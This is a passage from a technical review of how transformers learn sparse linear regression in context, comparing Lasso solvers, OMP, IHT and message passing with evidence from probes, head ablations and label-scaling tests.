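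Theory gives one reason looping can help. In gradient descent on the squared error, a step of size a multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue v by 1 − av. Suppose the training data contain only the eigenvalues 1 and 4. Two layers with step sizes 1 and 1/4 remove the error in both directions, but at an eigenvalue of 2.5 they leave 56% of it, with the sign reversed. A looped layer must use the same step size on every pass. With a step size of 0.4, two passes leave 36% of the error at 1 and 4 and none at 2.5, and more passes reduce any remaining error between 1 and 4.

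*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that, with linear attention, a model with separate weights in each layer can do badly on new covariances even after training on a wide range of them, while a looped model remains accurate over almost the whole range. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) bounds the error of a looped model trained with one covariance and tested on another. If the new covariance is between ζ and 2 − ζ times the old one in every direction, for some ζ above zero, each loop multiplies the squared error by roughly (1 − ζ)². Tripling the inputs multiplies the covariance by nine, which is well outside this range.

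Neither result applies when the prompt has fewer examples than coefficients, which is the case where sparsity matters most. The covariance of the prompt's inputs is then zero in some directions, so no positive ζ satisfies the condition. The eigenvalue range in the 2024 paper on depth and looping also excludes zero.

### Noise and longer prompts

A Lasso solver can handle noise only with the right penalty. For 20 examples and noise with standard deviation 0.5, α should be around 0.27, while the best value for Garg's noiseless task was 0.01. With that smaller penalty, even an exact solver would fit much of the noise. Garg's dense model had a similar problem. When tested with noise after noiseless training, it closely followed least squares at most prompt lengths, and its error also rose near 20 examples, where least squares is most sensitive to noise. Ridge regression would have been better,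 but the model could not have learned to use it from noiseless data.

Models trained on sparse tasks have rarely been tested on changed data. LinearPFN is a partial exception. It kept its lead in selecting variables when its developers changed the shape of the noise, but it had trained on noisy data from the start.

Longer prompts are easier for the Lasso, and a solver that averages over the examples can use the same step size at any length. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers can have trouble with longer prompts because of their position information. However, the transformer with signature features, trained on prompts of at most 128 examples, still matched the Lasso at finding the active features in prompts of 512.

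## Which other algorithms could a transformer use to exploit sparsity?

Instead of solving the Lasso, a transformer could select relevant coordinates one at a time, keep only the few largest coefficients at each step, or run approximate message passing, a relative of ISTA that needs far fewer steps. All of these methods are nonlinear in the labels, which is necessary because no method that is linear in the labels can exploit a random support.

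### Why the prediction has to be nonlinear in the labels

Fix the inputs X and the query x, and consider predictions of the form a·y, where the weights a may depend on X and x in any way. Ridge regression and minimum-norm least squares both have this form. If the labels are Xw* plus noise of variance σ², the expected squared error over tasks and noise is

E(a·y − x·w*)² = (Xᵀa − x)ᵀ M (Xᵀa − x) + σ²‖a‖², with M = E[w*w*ᵀ].

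The distribution of w* enters only through M, which depends only on that distribution's mean and covariance. Two priors with the same mean and covariance therefore have the same best linear predictor.

In Garg's task, each coefficient is drawn from a standard normal with probability 0.15 and is otherwise zero. The coefficients are uncorrelated, so M is 0.15 times the identity. A dense normal prior with variance 0.15 has the same M, and its posterior mean is given by ridge regression with μ = σ²/0.15, or by minimum-norm least squares if there is no noise. Both estimators are linear in the labels, so they are also the best linear predictors for the sparse task. Garg's transformer was far more accurate than the minimum-norm fit on ten noiseless examples, so its predictions must be nonlinear in the labels.

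The three-coefficient example, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), shows what goes wrong:

| True coefficients | Labels | True label for (1, 1, 0) | Minimum-norm prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2/3 |
| (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2/3 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 | 4/3 |

The labels in the last row are the sum of the labels in the other two rows. A linear predictor that got those two rows right would have to predict 4 in the last row, where the answer is 0. The minimum-norm fit is off by 4/3 in every row, and no linear predictor has a smaller average squared error over the three tasks.

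A linear predictor can use structure in M. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), all coefficient vectors lie in one low-dimensional subspace, so M is zero in every direction orthogonal to it, and the best linear predictor ignores those directions. The same applies when the support always lies in the first ten positions. M has no such structure when the support changes at random from prompt to prompt.

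Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so a transformer that exploits it must treat those axes differently from other directions, as soft-thresholding does. Nonlinearity alone is not enough. Suppose a method's predictions stay the same when we rotate all the inputs and the query together. Normally distributed inputs have the same distribution after a rotation, so the method has the same average error on a sparse w* as on a dense one of equal norm. Without noise, the best such method is again minimum-norm least squares.

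### Where can the nonlinearity come from?

The MLP is the most obvious place for a transformer to exploit sparsity. In the constructions from Bai, *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, and *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, the MLP applies soft-thresholding after attention computes a gradient.

Attention can also supply the nonlinearity, if the labels affect the attention weights and those weights pass through ReLU or softmax. Softmax is well suited to weighing candidates. *Learning a Gaussian Mixture for Sparsity Regularization in Inverse Problems* (2024) describes a sparse prior as a mixture of normal distributions, each confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and points out that the posterior mean resembles an attention operation, with softmax weights acting as the probabilities of the mixture components. But that paper's measurement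 matrix is fixed, whereas a transformer would have to compute new scores for each prompt.

One layer of linear attention without an MLP is not enough to exploit sparsity. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified block of this kind, which depends on the labels only through the sum of yᵢxᵢ and the average of yᵢ². When trained on labels f(w*·x) with a nonlinear f, the block learns only the linear part of f in the limit of large problems, and the rest acts as extra label noise that no amount of training data can remove. Sparse regression has linear labels, but the block can't exploit a random support either. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is linear in the labels, and the average of yᵢ² stays the same if all the labels change sign, so the average can't help when w* and −w* are equally likely.

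Stacking linear-attention layers removes this restriction, because later layers multiply quantities that already depend on the labels. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) shows that two such layers can adapt to the noise in each prompt. With two possible noise levels and unlimited examples, they match ridge regression tuned to the right level. They rescale by a factor that depends on the labels. This operation is nonlinear but treats all directions alike, so it does not help with sparsity. A first layer that reweights individual input features could help more. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* reports first-layer preprocessing in trained networks, which the next section covers.

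### When do depth and MLPs help?

How much a transformer gains from extra layers and MLPs depends on the distribution of w*. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares deep and shallow networks whose attention layers can share only a limited number of averages over the examples. The total number is the same for both, but a one-layer network has to fix all its averages in advance, while a deeper one spreads them over its layers and can base later averages on earlier results.

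For a normal prior on w*, it doesn't help the network to see the values of earlier averages before choosing later ones. The remaining uncertainty about w* depends on which averages the network has taken, not on their values, so the best choices are known from the start. In the experiments, deep and shallow networks had about the same error, with or without MLPs.

Raj and Reddy then designed a sparse prior for which the values do matter. The 255 coordinates are the branching points of a binary tree with eight levels, and each task follows one path from the root to a leaf. Only the eight coordinates on that path have non-zero coefficients, and the sign of each tells the network which branch to follow. A deep network can read the root coefficient, move to the correct branch and read the next one, using a single average per layer. A one-layer network has two main options:

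- It can measure individual coordinates, starting at the top of the tree. The first four levels alone have 15 of them.
- It can measure the sum over a whole level. This needs only one average per level, but the single non-zero coefficient is then mixed with noise from all the other coordinates. At the noise level used, the theory predicts that this works down to about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the step-by-step strategy.

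The trained networks followed this pattern. One-layer linear attention without MLPs did worst. Adding MLPs brought a one-layer network to about the level of the best strategy that Raj and Reddy found for choosing all averages in advance. The deep network did better, though not as well as the step-by-step strategy. To test whether the deep network was choosing its averages step by step, Raj and Reddy replaced the attention keys in its later layers with keys from a prompt for a different path. The error rose sharply when the two paths split near the root and the replacement began in an early layer.

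Raj and Reddy's theory assumes so many examples that averaging yᵢxᵢ gives w* plus a little noise. Garg's network can share all twenty entries of this average in a single layer, after which an MLP could estimate each coefficient separately. With only ten examples, however, the columns of X are strongly correlated, and each coefficient's estimate depends on the others. A solver then needs repeated steps to separate the coefficients, even though finding one position in a random support gives very little information about where the rest are.

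### Matching coordinates to the label

*A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm based on softmax attention instead of gradient steps. Each coordinate of each input is a separate token, and every non-zero coefficient equals 1, so each label is the sum of s coordinates of its input.

With s = 1, the label is a copy of one coordinate, and the transformer has to find out which. The construction represents numbers by vectors that are almost orthogonal unless the numbers are close. It has four attention layers with one head each:

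1. Each label attends to the coordinates of its own input. Those with nearly the same value as the label get the most weight, which gives every position a score.
2. Each label token averages the scores from all the examples so far, and the MLP picks the position with the highest average.
3. The coordinate tokens of the next input attend to this choice, which marks the coordinate at the chosen position.
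4. The final layer copies that coordinate's value to the place where the model makes its prediction.

For larger s, the construction finds one coordinate, removes its contribution from the label and searches again, a process Abernethy and colleagues call deflation. In their main theorem, the number of layers grows with the total number of coordinates, but the construction in their appendix needs only about four layers for each coordinate it finds, so its depth is proportional to s.

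The proof of this extension assumes that the vector for a label is the sum of the vectors for the coordinates that make it up. This is a problem because 0.7 is both 0.3 + 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.5, and a label token that contains only the number 0.7 can't match both sums if the vectors for those four numbers are almost orthogonal. The one-coordinate construction doesn't need this assumption.

The paper's sample bound is on the order of s·log(d/ε)/ε examples for an average absolute error of at most 2ε. For one relevant coordinate out of five and ε = 0.1, this is about 39 examples, ignoring constants. That is far more than needed for normally distributed inputs, where one noiseless example identifies the relevant coordinate because no two coordinates have the same value.

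Abernethy and colleagues trained networks with eight layers and one head per layer. With five coordinates, one of them relevant, and normally distributed inputs, the error fell to zero after a single example, and attention in the last layer concentrated on the correct coordinate. With inputs of +1 and −1, several coordinates can match the labels at first. In a sample prompt, attention spread evenly over the coordinates that still matched. Attention in layer 6 went to earlier labels, which is consistent with the network combining scores across examples.

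With ten coordinates, three of them relevant, the last layer still attended mainly to the right positions, but the pattern in layer 6 was gone. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the final step than for the search. In this format, any algorithm has to get the relevant values from their tokens, so attention to those tokens doesn't show how the network found the relevant coordinates. The full deflation procedure would also need about twelve layers to find three coordinates, more than the network has.

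The task is much narrower than Garg's because the coefficients are all 0 or 1, so only the positions of the 1s are unknown. If the coefficient were 0.7, the label would no longer equal the relevant coordinate, and matching values would fail. The format also differs, since Garg's prompts put a whole input into one token. For that format, the appendix sketches a version for s = 1 that finds the position one binary digit at a time, so its depth grows only with log d.

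### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also finds one position at a time, but it allows any coefficient values. It starts with w = 0 and an empty set S, and repeats two steps:

1. Add to S the position j with the largest |Xⱼᵀ(y − Xw)|, where Xⱼ is the j-th column of X, scaled to length one.
2. Set w to the least-squares fit that uses only the positions in S.

In the three-coefficient example, OMP finds any single non-zero coefficient in one round, far faster than ISTA. It needs three rounds for Garg's task. But OMP never drops a position it has chosen, so an early mistake uses up one of those rounds.

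Attention can compute the correlations in step 1, just as it computes ISTA's gradient, but choosing the largest correlation is harder. *Deep greedy unfolding* (Mohammad-Taheri, Colbrook and Brugiapaglia, 2025) explains why sorting makes such algorithms difficult to turn into trainable networks. Small changes to the correlations either leave the position of the largest one unchanged or make it jump, so the position's gradient is zero or undefined. That gradient therefore can't be used to adjust the parameters that produced the correlations.

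Their solution, Soft-OMP, replaces the choice with softmax(v/τ), where v contains the absolute correlations and τ is a temperature. OMP's selected column becomes a weighted mixture of all columns. A low temperature keeps the mixture close to a single column, but small changes in v can then have large effects, which makes training harder. A high temperature is smoother but less accurate. For the labels (2, 2) in the small example, the correlations are 2, 2 and 2.83, and one round gives:

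| Temperature | Weight on the correct column | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| OMP | 1 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, Soft-OMP does worse than the minimum-norm fit, which predicts 1.33. Mohammad-Taheri and colleagues prove that Soft-OMP stays close to OMP if the temperature is low enough compared with the gap between the two largest correlations. That gap depends on the data, so no fixed temperature works for every prompt.

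A transformer's softmax attention chooses between tokens. In Garg's format the tokens are examples, but OMP has to choose between coordinates inside a vector, so the MLP would have to compare them. The format used by Abernethy and colleagues suits this kind of search because it has one coordinate per token, which lets attention compare them directly.

The least-squares fit is another obstacle, since it requires inverting X_SᵀX_S, and S changes between prompts. A transformer could approximate the fit with gradient steps restricted to S. If each selection and each gradient step took one layer, a 12-layer network could run three rounds with three gradient steps each.

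### Iterative hard thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) avoids the separate fit. Its update is

wᵏ⁺¹ = H_s( wᵏ + ηXᵀ(y − Xwᵏ) ),

where H_s keeps the s entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. The only difference from ISTA is the thresholding, which doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps. For w* = (0, 0, 2) and a step size of 1/3, IHT finds the correct position immediately, and the error then falls by a factor of three at each step.

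IHT can also converge to the wrong solution. For w* = (2, 0, 0), the first gradient step gives (2/3, 0, 2/3), so the first and third coefficients tie. If IHT keeps the third, it converges to (0, 0, 1). Scaling the columns of X to the same length would break the tie in favour of the first, correct coefficient, but a transformer would have to compute the column lengths for every prompt.

Bai's attention heads could perform the gradient step unchanged. The MLP would have to rank the coefficients, which takes 190 comparisons for d = 20 if it compares every pair. It could only approximate H_s, because a ReLU network is continuous and H_s jumps when two coefficients swap places in the ranking. Removing every coefficient below a fixed cut-off would be simpler. This needs no ranking and only a few ReLU units per coefficient, but the cut-off has to suit the size of the coefficients, as the thresholds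 of learned solvers do.

### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) keeps ISTA's soft-thresholding but changes the residual. Scale X so that its entries have variance 1/n, start from w⁰ = 0 and r⁰ = y, and let sₖ be the number of non-zero entries in wᵏ. The updates are

rᵏ = y − Xwᵏ + (sₖ/n) rᵏ⁻¹,

wᵏ⁺¹ = S_θₖ( wᵏ + Xᵀrᵏ ).

The added multiple of the previous residual is the Onsager correction, which comes from statistical physics. ISTA reuses the same X at every step, so the errors in its estimate become correlated with X. The correction removes most of this correlation. For large random matrices, wᵏ + Xᵀrᵏ then behaves like w* plus independent normal noise, whose variance is predicted by a formula called state evolution.

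Estimating each coefficient is now a one-dimensional problem with a noisy observation. If the prior is known, each step can therefore replace soft-thresholding with a better estimator, the posterior mean. AMP with this choice is called Bayes AMP.

*A Concise Tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (Zou and Yang, 2022) compares solvers on a Lasso problem with 1,024 coefficients, about 5% of them non-zero, and 512 examples. AMP converged in 18 iterations, FISTA in 108 and ISTA in 235. AMP's correction changes how fast the method converges, but not the solution it reaches. However, AMP often fails to converge for matrices whose entries are not independent. Garg's inputs are independent, but the theory behind AMP describes the limit of large problems, and a 10 × 20 matrix is very small.

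A network can learn the right replacement for soft-thresholding from data. In *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) built networks whose layers are AMP steps, each with a small trainable network in place of the thresholding function. They prove that gradient descent finds nearly the same functions as Bayes AMP when the coefficients are independent and have a smooth distribution. The theorem doesn't directly cover exact sparsity, because a coefficient that is exactly zero with positive probability doesn't have a smooth distribution. In experiments, adding other trainable parameters gave lower errors than Bayes AMP on small problems and on some matrices with non-normal entries. These networks are not transformers, because AMP is built into their design.

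AMP would fit into transformer layers more easily than OMP. Expanding the residual formula shows that rᵏ always has the form ay − Xu, where the number a and the vector u are the same for all examples. Bai's layer can compute a weighted sum of such residuals if each token has one more slot for u. For a given prompt length, state evolution approximately predicts sₖ/n, so each layer could store it as a fixed weight. The MLP would then only need to apply the threshold and update u, and one AMP step would take one layer.

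No published construction seems to run OMP, IHT or AMP in a transformer, and no study seems to have found any of them in a trained model. The deflation procedure of Abernethy and colleagues comes closest to OMP. IHT and AMP both use a gradient step much like ISTA's, so finding such a step in a trained transformer's attention would not show which of the three it runs.

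## Does the inside of a trained transformer match any of these algorithms?

As far as anyone has shown, trained transformers match these algorithms only loosely. In transformers trained on sparse regression, the first attention layer works differently from the later ones, which is consistent with a method that rescales the inputs and then runs gradient descent. But several other algorithms would produce the same pattern, and the experiments that found it left out the MLPs, where a transformer running a Lasso solver would do the thresholding.

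### Why error curves aren't enough

ISTA, FISTA and approximate message passing all minimise the same Lasso objective. When they converge, they return the same coefficients, with a normalised error of about 0.08 on Garg's task at ten examples. Garg's transformer scored 0.09. Even if its predictions agreed with the Lasso's on every prompt, nobody could tell from them which of the three solvers it was running, or whether it was running some other one. The differences are in the intermediate steps:

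| Algorithm | Estimate after each step | Coefficients off the support |
|---|---|---|
| ISTA with a small fixed penalty | Improves slowly, by the same update each time | Exactly zero, but only after many steps |
| Learned solver with falling thresholds | Error shrinks by a roughly constant factor | Exactly zero from early on |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Gains one non-zero coefficient per round | Exactly zero unless chosen by mistake |
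| Gradient descent | Improves only in directions the examples cover | Small but not zero |
| Exhaustive search | No estimate until the supports have been compared | Exactly zero |

Researchers usually look for an intermediate estimate with a linear probe, a linear map fitted from a layer's hidden vectors to a target quantity. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) fits a separate probe by least squares for each of 12 layers and measures its error on 256 prompts not used in the fit.

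For sparse regression, the natural target for a probe is w*, and simple benchmarks help to interpret the probe's error. A linear map from the raw prompt to w* can do no better than always predicting zero, because the inputs average zero, which makes the labels alone uncorrelated with the coefficients. One gradient step from zero, with the best fixed step size, has a normalised error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), or 0.68 for d = 20 and n = 10 examples. If a probe did much better than that after one layer, the layer must be doing more than a plain gradient step.

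The estimate may not improve steadily from layer to layer, though. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* cites earlier work in which layer normalisation performs division, which lets a transformer approximate a closed-form solution without iterating. Exact zeros are also hard to detect with a probe, because small errors in the probe's fitted map turn them into small non-zero numbers.

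The strongest kind of match is one found in the weights. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained a transformer with linear attention and no MLPs to fill in missing blocks of low-rank matrices. They wrote out the trained layers' computation algebraically and found that the model used a single update rule in three different computational settings, although the training did not specify an iterative method.

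Matching a trained transformer to an algorithm is much harder when the model has softmax attention, MLPs and normalisation. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether findings about learned algorithms in simplified models carry over to standard transformers, even for ordinary least squares.

### Removing attention heads

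The main direct evidence on sparse tasks comes from *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, a 2024 paper by Xingwu Chen, Lei Zhao and Difan Zou. They trained transformers with three to six layers and one to eight heads per layer on tasks with d = 16 and s = 4. The hidden vectors had 256 dimensions, and the label noise had a standard deviation between 0 and 0.8. Each training prompt contained 12 examples and four queries, and each model saw about 20 million prompts.

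Models with four or eight heads usually had lower errors than models with one, although all had the same number of parameters. To find out which heads mattered, the team set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose on 8,192 prompts of ten examples. If removing head j from layer i raises the error by Δᵢⱼ, that head's importance score is

Wᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ / Σₖ Δᵢₖ,

so the scores in each layer add up to 1. In the first layer, no head clearly stood out. In each later layer, one head had a much higher score than the others.

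The scores compare heads only within a layer. Increases in error of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same scores as increases a hundred times smaller, so the scores don't show how much a layer matters. Two heads that compute the same thing can also both look unimportant, because when one is removed, the other still computes it.

The averaging also exaggerates the dominance of one head. Chen, Zhao and Zou trained a separate model for each of five noise levels, sorted the scores within each layer from largest to smallest, and then averaged across models. Some sorting makes sense, since head 3 in one model doesn't correspond to head 3 in another. But if eight heads divided the total at random, with every division equally likely, the top-ranked share would average 0.34, compared with 0.125 for equal shares. The first layer's scores still came out nearly equal after the same procedure, so sorting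 can't explain the contrast between the layers.

They then tested the pattern by pruning every layer after the first down to its most important head. In a model with six layers and eight heads per layer, this leaves 13 of the 48 heads. After 60,000 more training steps, the pruned model was almost as accurate as the original. At each layer, linear probes for the label had nearly the same error in the pruned model as in the original. The probes gave a different, worse result in models trained with only one head per layer.

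This shows that one head per later layer is enough. It is weaker evidence that the original model used only one, because the pruned model may have changed its method over 60,000 steps, almost a fifth of the length of the original training. The probes predicted the query's label, not w*, so they show how accuracy changes from layer to layer but not whether any layer holds a coefficient vector.

### Do the heads fit a Lasso solver?

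Trained transformers don't literally fit the published constructions. Bai's layer uses two heads for each ISTA step. Removing either should do about the same damage, so each would score about one half. The LISTA-VM construction uses four heads.

However, those constructions pair their heads only to handle residuals of both signs, which one softmax head can do approximately. Suppose it gives example j a score of b·rⱼ, where rⱼ is the residual and b is small. Its output is then close to

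x̄ + (b/n) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄) xⱼ,

where x̄ and r̄ are the average input and the average residual. If an earlier layer has stored x̄, the MLP can subtract it, and what remains is close to the gradient of the squared error. The MLP could then apply soft-thresholding. A network like this would have one important head in each later layer and would still be running something like ISTA.

Masking attention heads can't show whether a trained transformer implements ISTA or gradient descent. Both algorithms need the same information from attention and differ in what the MLP does with it, and masking heads leaves the MLPs unchanged.

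### Rescaling the inputs before gradient descent

Chen, Zhao and Zou propose an algorithm without any thresholding. The first layer estimates how strongly each input coordinate is correlated with the label,

r̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ,

and multiplies coordinate j by r̂ⱼ in every example and in the query. The later layers run gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. With independent, standardised inputs and many examples, r̂ⱼ approaches the true coefficient, so the irrelevant coordinates nearly vanish.

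It is easier to compare this with other solvers in terms of the original inputs. If u is the coefficient vector for those inputs and R̂ is the diagonal matrix of the correlations, each step becomes

u ← u − (η/n) R̂² Xᵀ(Xu − y).

This is ordinary gradient descent, except that each coordinate j has its own step size, proportional to r̂ⱼ². The step sizes depend on the labels through the correlations, so the method is nonlinear in the labels, as any method that exploits a random support must be.

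In the three-coefficient example, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels (2, 2), the correlations are (1, 1, 2). With a suitable step size, one step of the rescaled gradient method reaches (0.22, 0.22, 1.78), which fits both examples exactly. Its prediction for the query (1, 1, 0) is 0.44, compared with 1.33 for the minimum-norm fit and a true label of 0. ISTA with λ = 0.3 takes 18 steps to remove the wrong coefficients, but the rescaled method never removes them, because the gradient is zero once the labels fit.

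The proof that transformer layers can do this uses linear attention without MLPs. It needs one first-layer head per input coordinate, which means 16 for these tasks. The trained models had at most eight.

### How much does rescaling help?

The clearest theoretical result is for standard normal inputs and non-zero coefficients of ±1/√s. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the rescaled method is at most of the order of

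σ² (s/n + ds²/n²).

Ridge regression, least squares and plain gradient descent have error of at least order σ²d/n when n is larger than d, and at least order 1 − n/d when n is smaller. With enough examples, rescaling replaces the d in σ²d/n with roughly s, as the Lasso does.

But the theorem requires n to be at least on the order of t²s³d^(2/3), where t is the number of gradient steps. For d = 16, s = 4 and a single step, this is about 400 examples, ignoring constant factors. A prompt can meet this condition with fewer examples than coefficients only if d is larger than about s⁹, which is 262,144 for s = 4. The paper notes that its method is comparable to the Lasso when n is at least on the order of d, and worse on shorter prompts.

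A rough calculation shows why short prompts are difficult. With d = 16, s = 4, ten examples and no noise, the correlation for a relevant coordinate averages 0.5 in absolute value if its sign is usually right. The correlation for an irrelevant coordinate averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the largest of the 12 is typically around 0.6, so the first layer would often give an irrelevant coordinate more weight than a relevant one. A network that matches the Lasso on ten-example prompts probably has to revise its estimate of the support in later layers, which this algorithm doesn't do.

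### Does the first layer really rescale the inputs?

Chen, Zhao and Zou gave trained models prompts with 117 labelled examples and 11 queries. They took the queries' hidden vectors after the first layer, ran gradient descent on ten of them with their true labels, and tested the result on the eleventh. Vectors from models with four or eight heads gave lower errors than vectors from a single-head model.

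The first layer therefore puts something useful into the queries' vectors, but it needn't be rescaled inputs. After one ordinary gradient step, a query's vector could contain a preliminary prediction of its label, and with 117 examples that prediction would be quite good. Gradient descent on such vectors would also do well. A more direct test would be whether the vectors contain the products r̂ⱼxⱼ and whether changing those products alters the final prediction as the algorithm implies.

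A control experiment better supports a link with sparsity, because models with more heads had no clear advantage when all 16 coefficients were non-zero. Extra heads therefore seem to help the network exploit sparsity, though other sparse methods might use them too. The contrast between first and later layers also appeared with correlated inputs and in models where each token attends only to earlier ones.

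The team separately ran the proposed algorithm on the data, without a transformer, and it beat plain gradient descent. This shows that the algorithm works, but not whether a trained transformer runs it.

### What did the Lasso and LISTA-VM experiments measure?

Neither paper compared the trained network's internal steps with its construction. Bai and colleagues evaluated their trained transformers by their errors on 6,400 test prompts. Their sparse model would also be awkward to probe, because an additional loss trained 20 entries of certain hidden vectors to equal w* one layer before the end. Finding w* there would only confirm that the training worked. Reading the same entries after each earlier layer would be more informative, because those layers had no such target, although the network could store its earlier estimates elsewhere.

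The experiments in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* compare label errors, and the appendix adds results for LISTA-type baselines. The closest thing to an internal check is the fixed read-out, which uses only the part of the final vector that holds w in the proof.

The paper doesn't report what that part of the vector contains after layers 1 to 11, whether its errors shrink at the rate in the proof, or whether the trained attention matrices resemble the constructed ones. The first two would be convenient to check in the small transformer, because the proof specifies which 20 of the vector's 42 numbers to look at, so there is no need to fit a probe.

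### Scaling the labels

One way to test this without access to the network's internals is to multiply every label in a prompt by a positive number c, keep the inputs fixed, and see how the prediction changes.

If the targets are all multiplied by c, least squares gives exactly c times its old answer. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) proves a more general version of this for linear and ridge regression. The answer from exhaustive search also scales by c, because every support's squared error is multiplied by c² and the ranking stays the same.

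The Lasso with a fixed λ does not. Writing its coefficients as w = cv turns the objective into

½‖cy − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁ = c² [ ½‖y − Xv‖² + (λ/c)‖v‖₁ ].

Multiplying the labels by c in effect divides λ by c. In the small example with λ = 0.3, doubling the labels raises the kept coefficient from 1.85 to 3.85, slightly more than double. Dividing the labels by 20 sets all the coefficients to zero.

| Method | Answer when the labels are multiplied by c |
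|---|---|
| Minimum norm, ridge, exhaustive search, orthogonal matching pursuit | c times the old answer |
| Lasso with fixed λ | c times the answer with penalty λ/c |
| Learned solver with fixed thresholds | c times the answer with thresholds divided by c |
| Correlation rescaling, then gradient descent | c times the answer with step size c²η |

The last row follows from the update above, where the squared correlations multiply the step size. With the step size that fits the small example in one step, doubling the labels makes the steps four times too long, and gradient descent diverges. Halving the labels slows gradient descent, so 11 steps remove only 96% of the error in the fitted labels. The Lasso does relatively better with larger labels, so the two methods should be easy to tell apart.

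For models trained without noise, however, the test can barely distinguish the Lasso from exhaustive search on prompts where both find the right support. With the penalty Garg's team used, the Lasso shrinks each coefficient by about 0.01, so doubling the labels changes the rescaled coefficients by about 0.005. A trained network is not precise enough for a difference that small to be detected. Even Garg's dense model departed from exact scaling when the team doubled the coefficients, which also doubled the labels.

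Models trained on noisy labels are better to test. With 20 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.5, a suitable Lasso penalty shrinks each coefficient by about 0.27, and doubling the labels would roughly halve that shrinkage relative to the coefficient's size. The Bayes-optimal predictor isn't proportional to the labels either, but it responds differently to doubling them. In the single-coefficient example from the section on optimal prediction, doubling the observation from 1 to 2 multiplies the posterior mean by 2.2 and the soft-thresholded value by 3.

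The network's architecture can also break proportionality. *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms* (2024) notes that ReLU preserves scaling but the sigmoid does not. Softmax and layer normalisation generally don't either. Non-proportional predictions are therefore evidence for the Lasso only if they follow the Lasso's answers for λ/c over a range of values of c.

### Comparing layers with ISTA's steps

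A more detailed test would run ISTA on each prompt, save its estimate after every step, and check whether a probe can recover step k's estimate from layer k. Which tokens to probe depends on the construction, since Bai's puts the same estimate in every token, while the one in *Transformers with Signatures* keeps it in the last token.

Success with such a probe could be misleading, because the iterates of any good solver correlate with w* and with each other. The probe should therefore predict ISTA's mistakes better than it predicts those of FISTA or approximate message passing, ideally on prompts with four to eight examples, where mistakes are common.

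Testing the update itself would be even better. Researchers could decode the estimate before a layer, apply one exact ISTA step to it, and measure how far the result is from the estimate decoded after the layer.

Looped models make this easier because they repeat one layer by design. For dense regression, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* proves that training converges. Yang and colleagues trained their looped transformer so that its performance would improve or level off with more passes. If a model like this solves the Lasso on sparse tasks, its estimate should settle at the Lasso solution for some λ, and the same λ should work for every prompt of a given length.

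### Changing the estimate inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers can change the decoded estimate and see how this affects the later layers.

Adding a small amount to a zero coefficient in the transformer's estimate can reveal thresholding, even when a probe is too noisy to show exact zeros. In the small example with λ = 0.3, suppose ISTA has reached the Lasso solution (0, 0, 1.85) and someone adds 0.05 to the first coefficient. The next step sets that coefficient back to exactly zero. It does the same for any addition up to 0.075, but an addition of 0.2 leaves the coefficient at 0.083. Plain gradient descent has no such cut-off. If it has reached the exact fit (0, 0, 2), adding 0.05 to the first coefficient permanently changes the estimate by about (0.017, 0.017, −0.017), because the examples give no information in that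 direction.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, intervened in a similar way on sparse regression, but on the support instead of a coefficient vector. Their tasks had 16 coordinates and four possible non-overlapping supports of four coordinates each. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer with 128-dimensional hidden vectors.

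Early in training, the model's errors resembled those of a weighted Lasso on all 16 coordinates. It then learned to recognise one of the four supports, and its error on tasks with that support fell to the level of regression on four coordinates. Later it learned to distinguish the other three. From layer 5 on, prompts with different supports formed separate clusters of hidden vectors.

The team then replaced a prompt's layer-5 vectors with the average vectors for one of the supports. At the end of training, using the correct support's average lowered the error, and using another's raised it sharply. At the intermediate stage, swapping averages among the three supports that the model couldn't yet distinguish raised the error only slightly. The later layers therefore use what layer 5 encodes about the support.

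Recognising one of four familiar supports is much easier than finding any of the 1,820 possible sets of four positions out of 16. A network can learn a separate regression method for each of the four supports, and when Han and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time, each support seemed to depend on a different set of heads. The comparison between the network early in training and the Lasso is based on error curves, so it doesn't show which solver the network runs.

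They also trained a model on a mixture of dense, sparse and two kinds of nonlinear regression. The model relied on largely the same attention heads for the dense and sparse tasks, which they took as evidence of a shared algorithm. But the heads would also overlap if the model used gradient descent for the dense tasks and ISTA for the sparse ones, since attention computes the same gradient for both.
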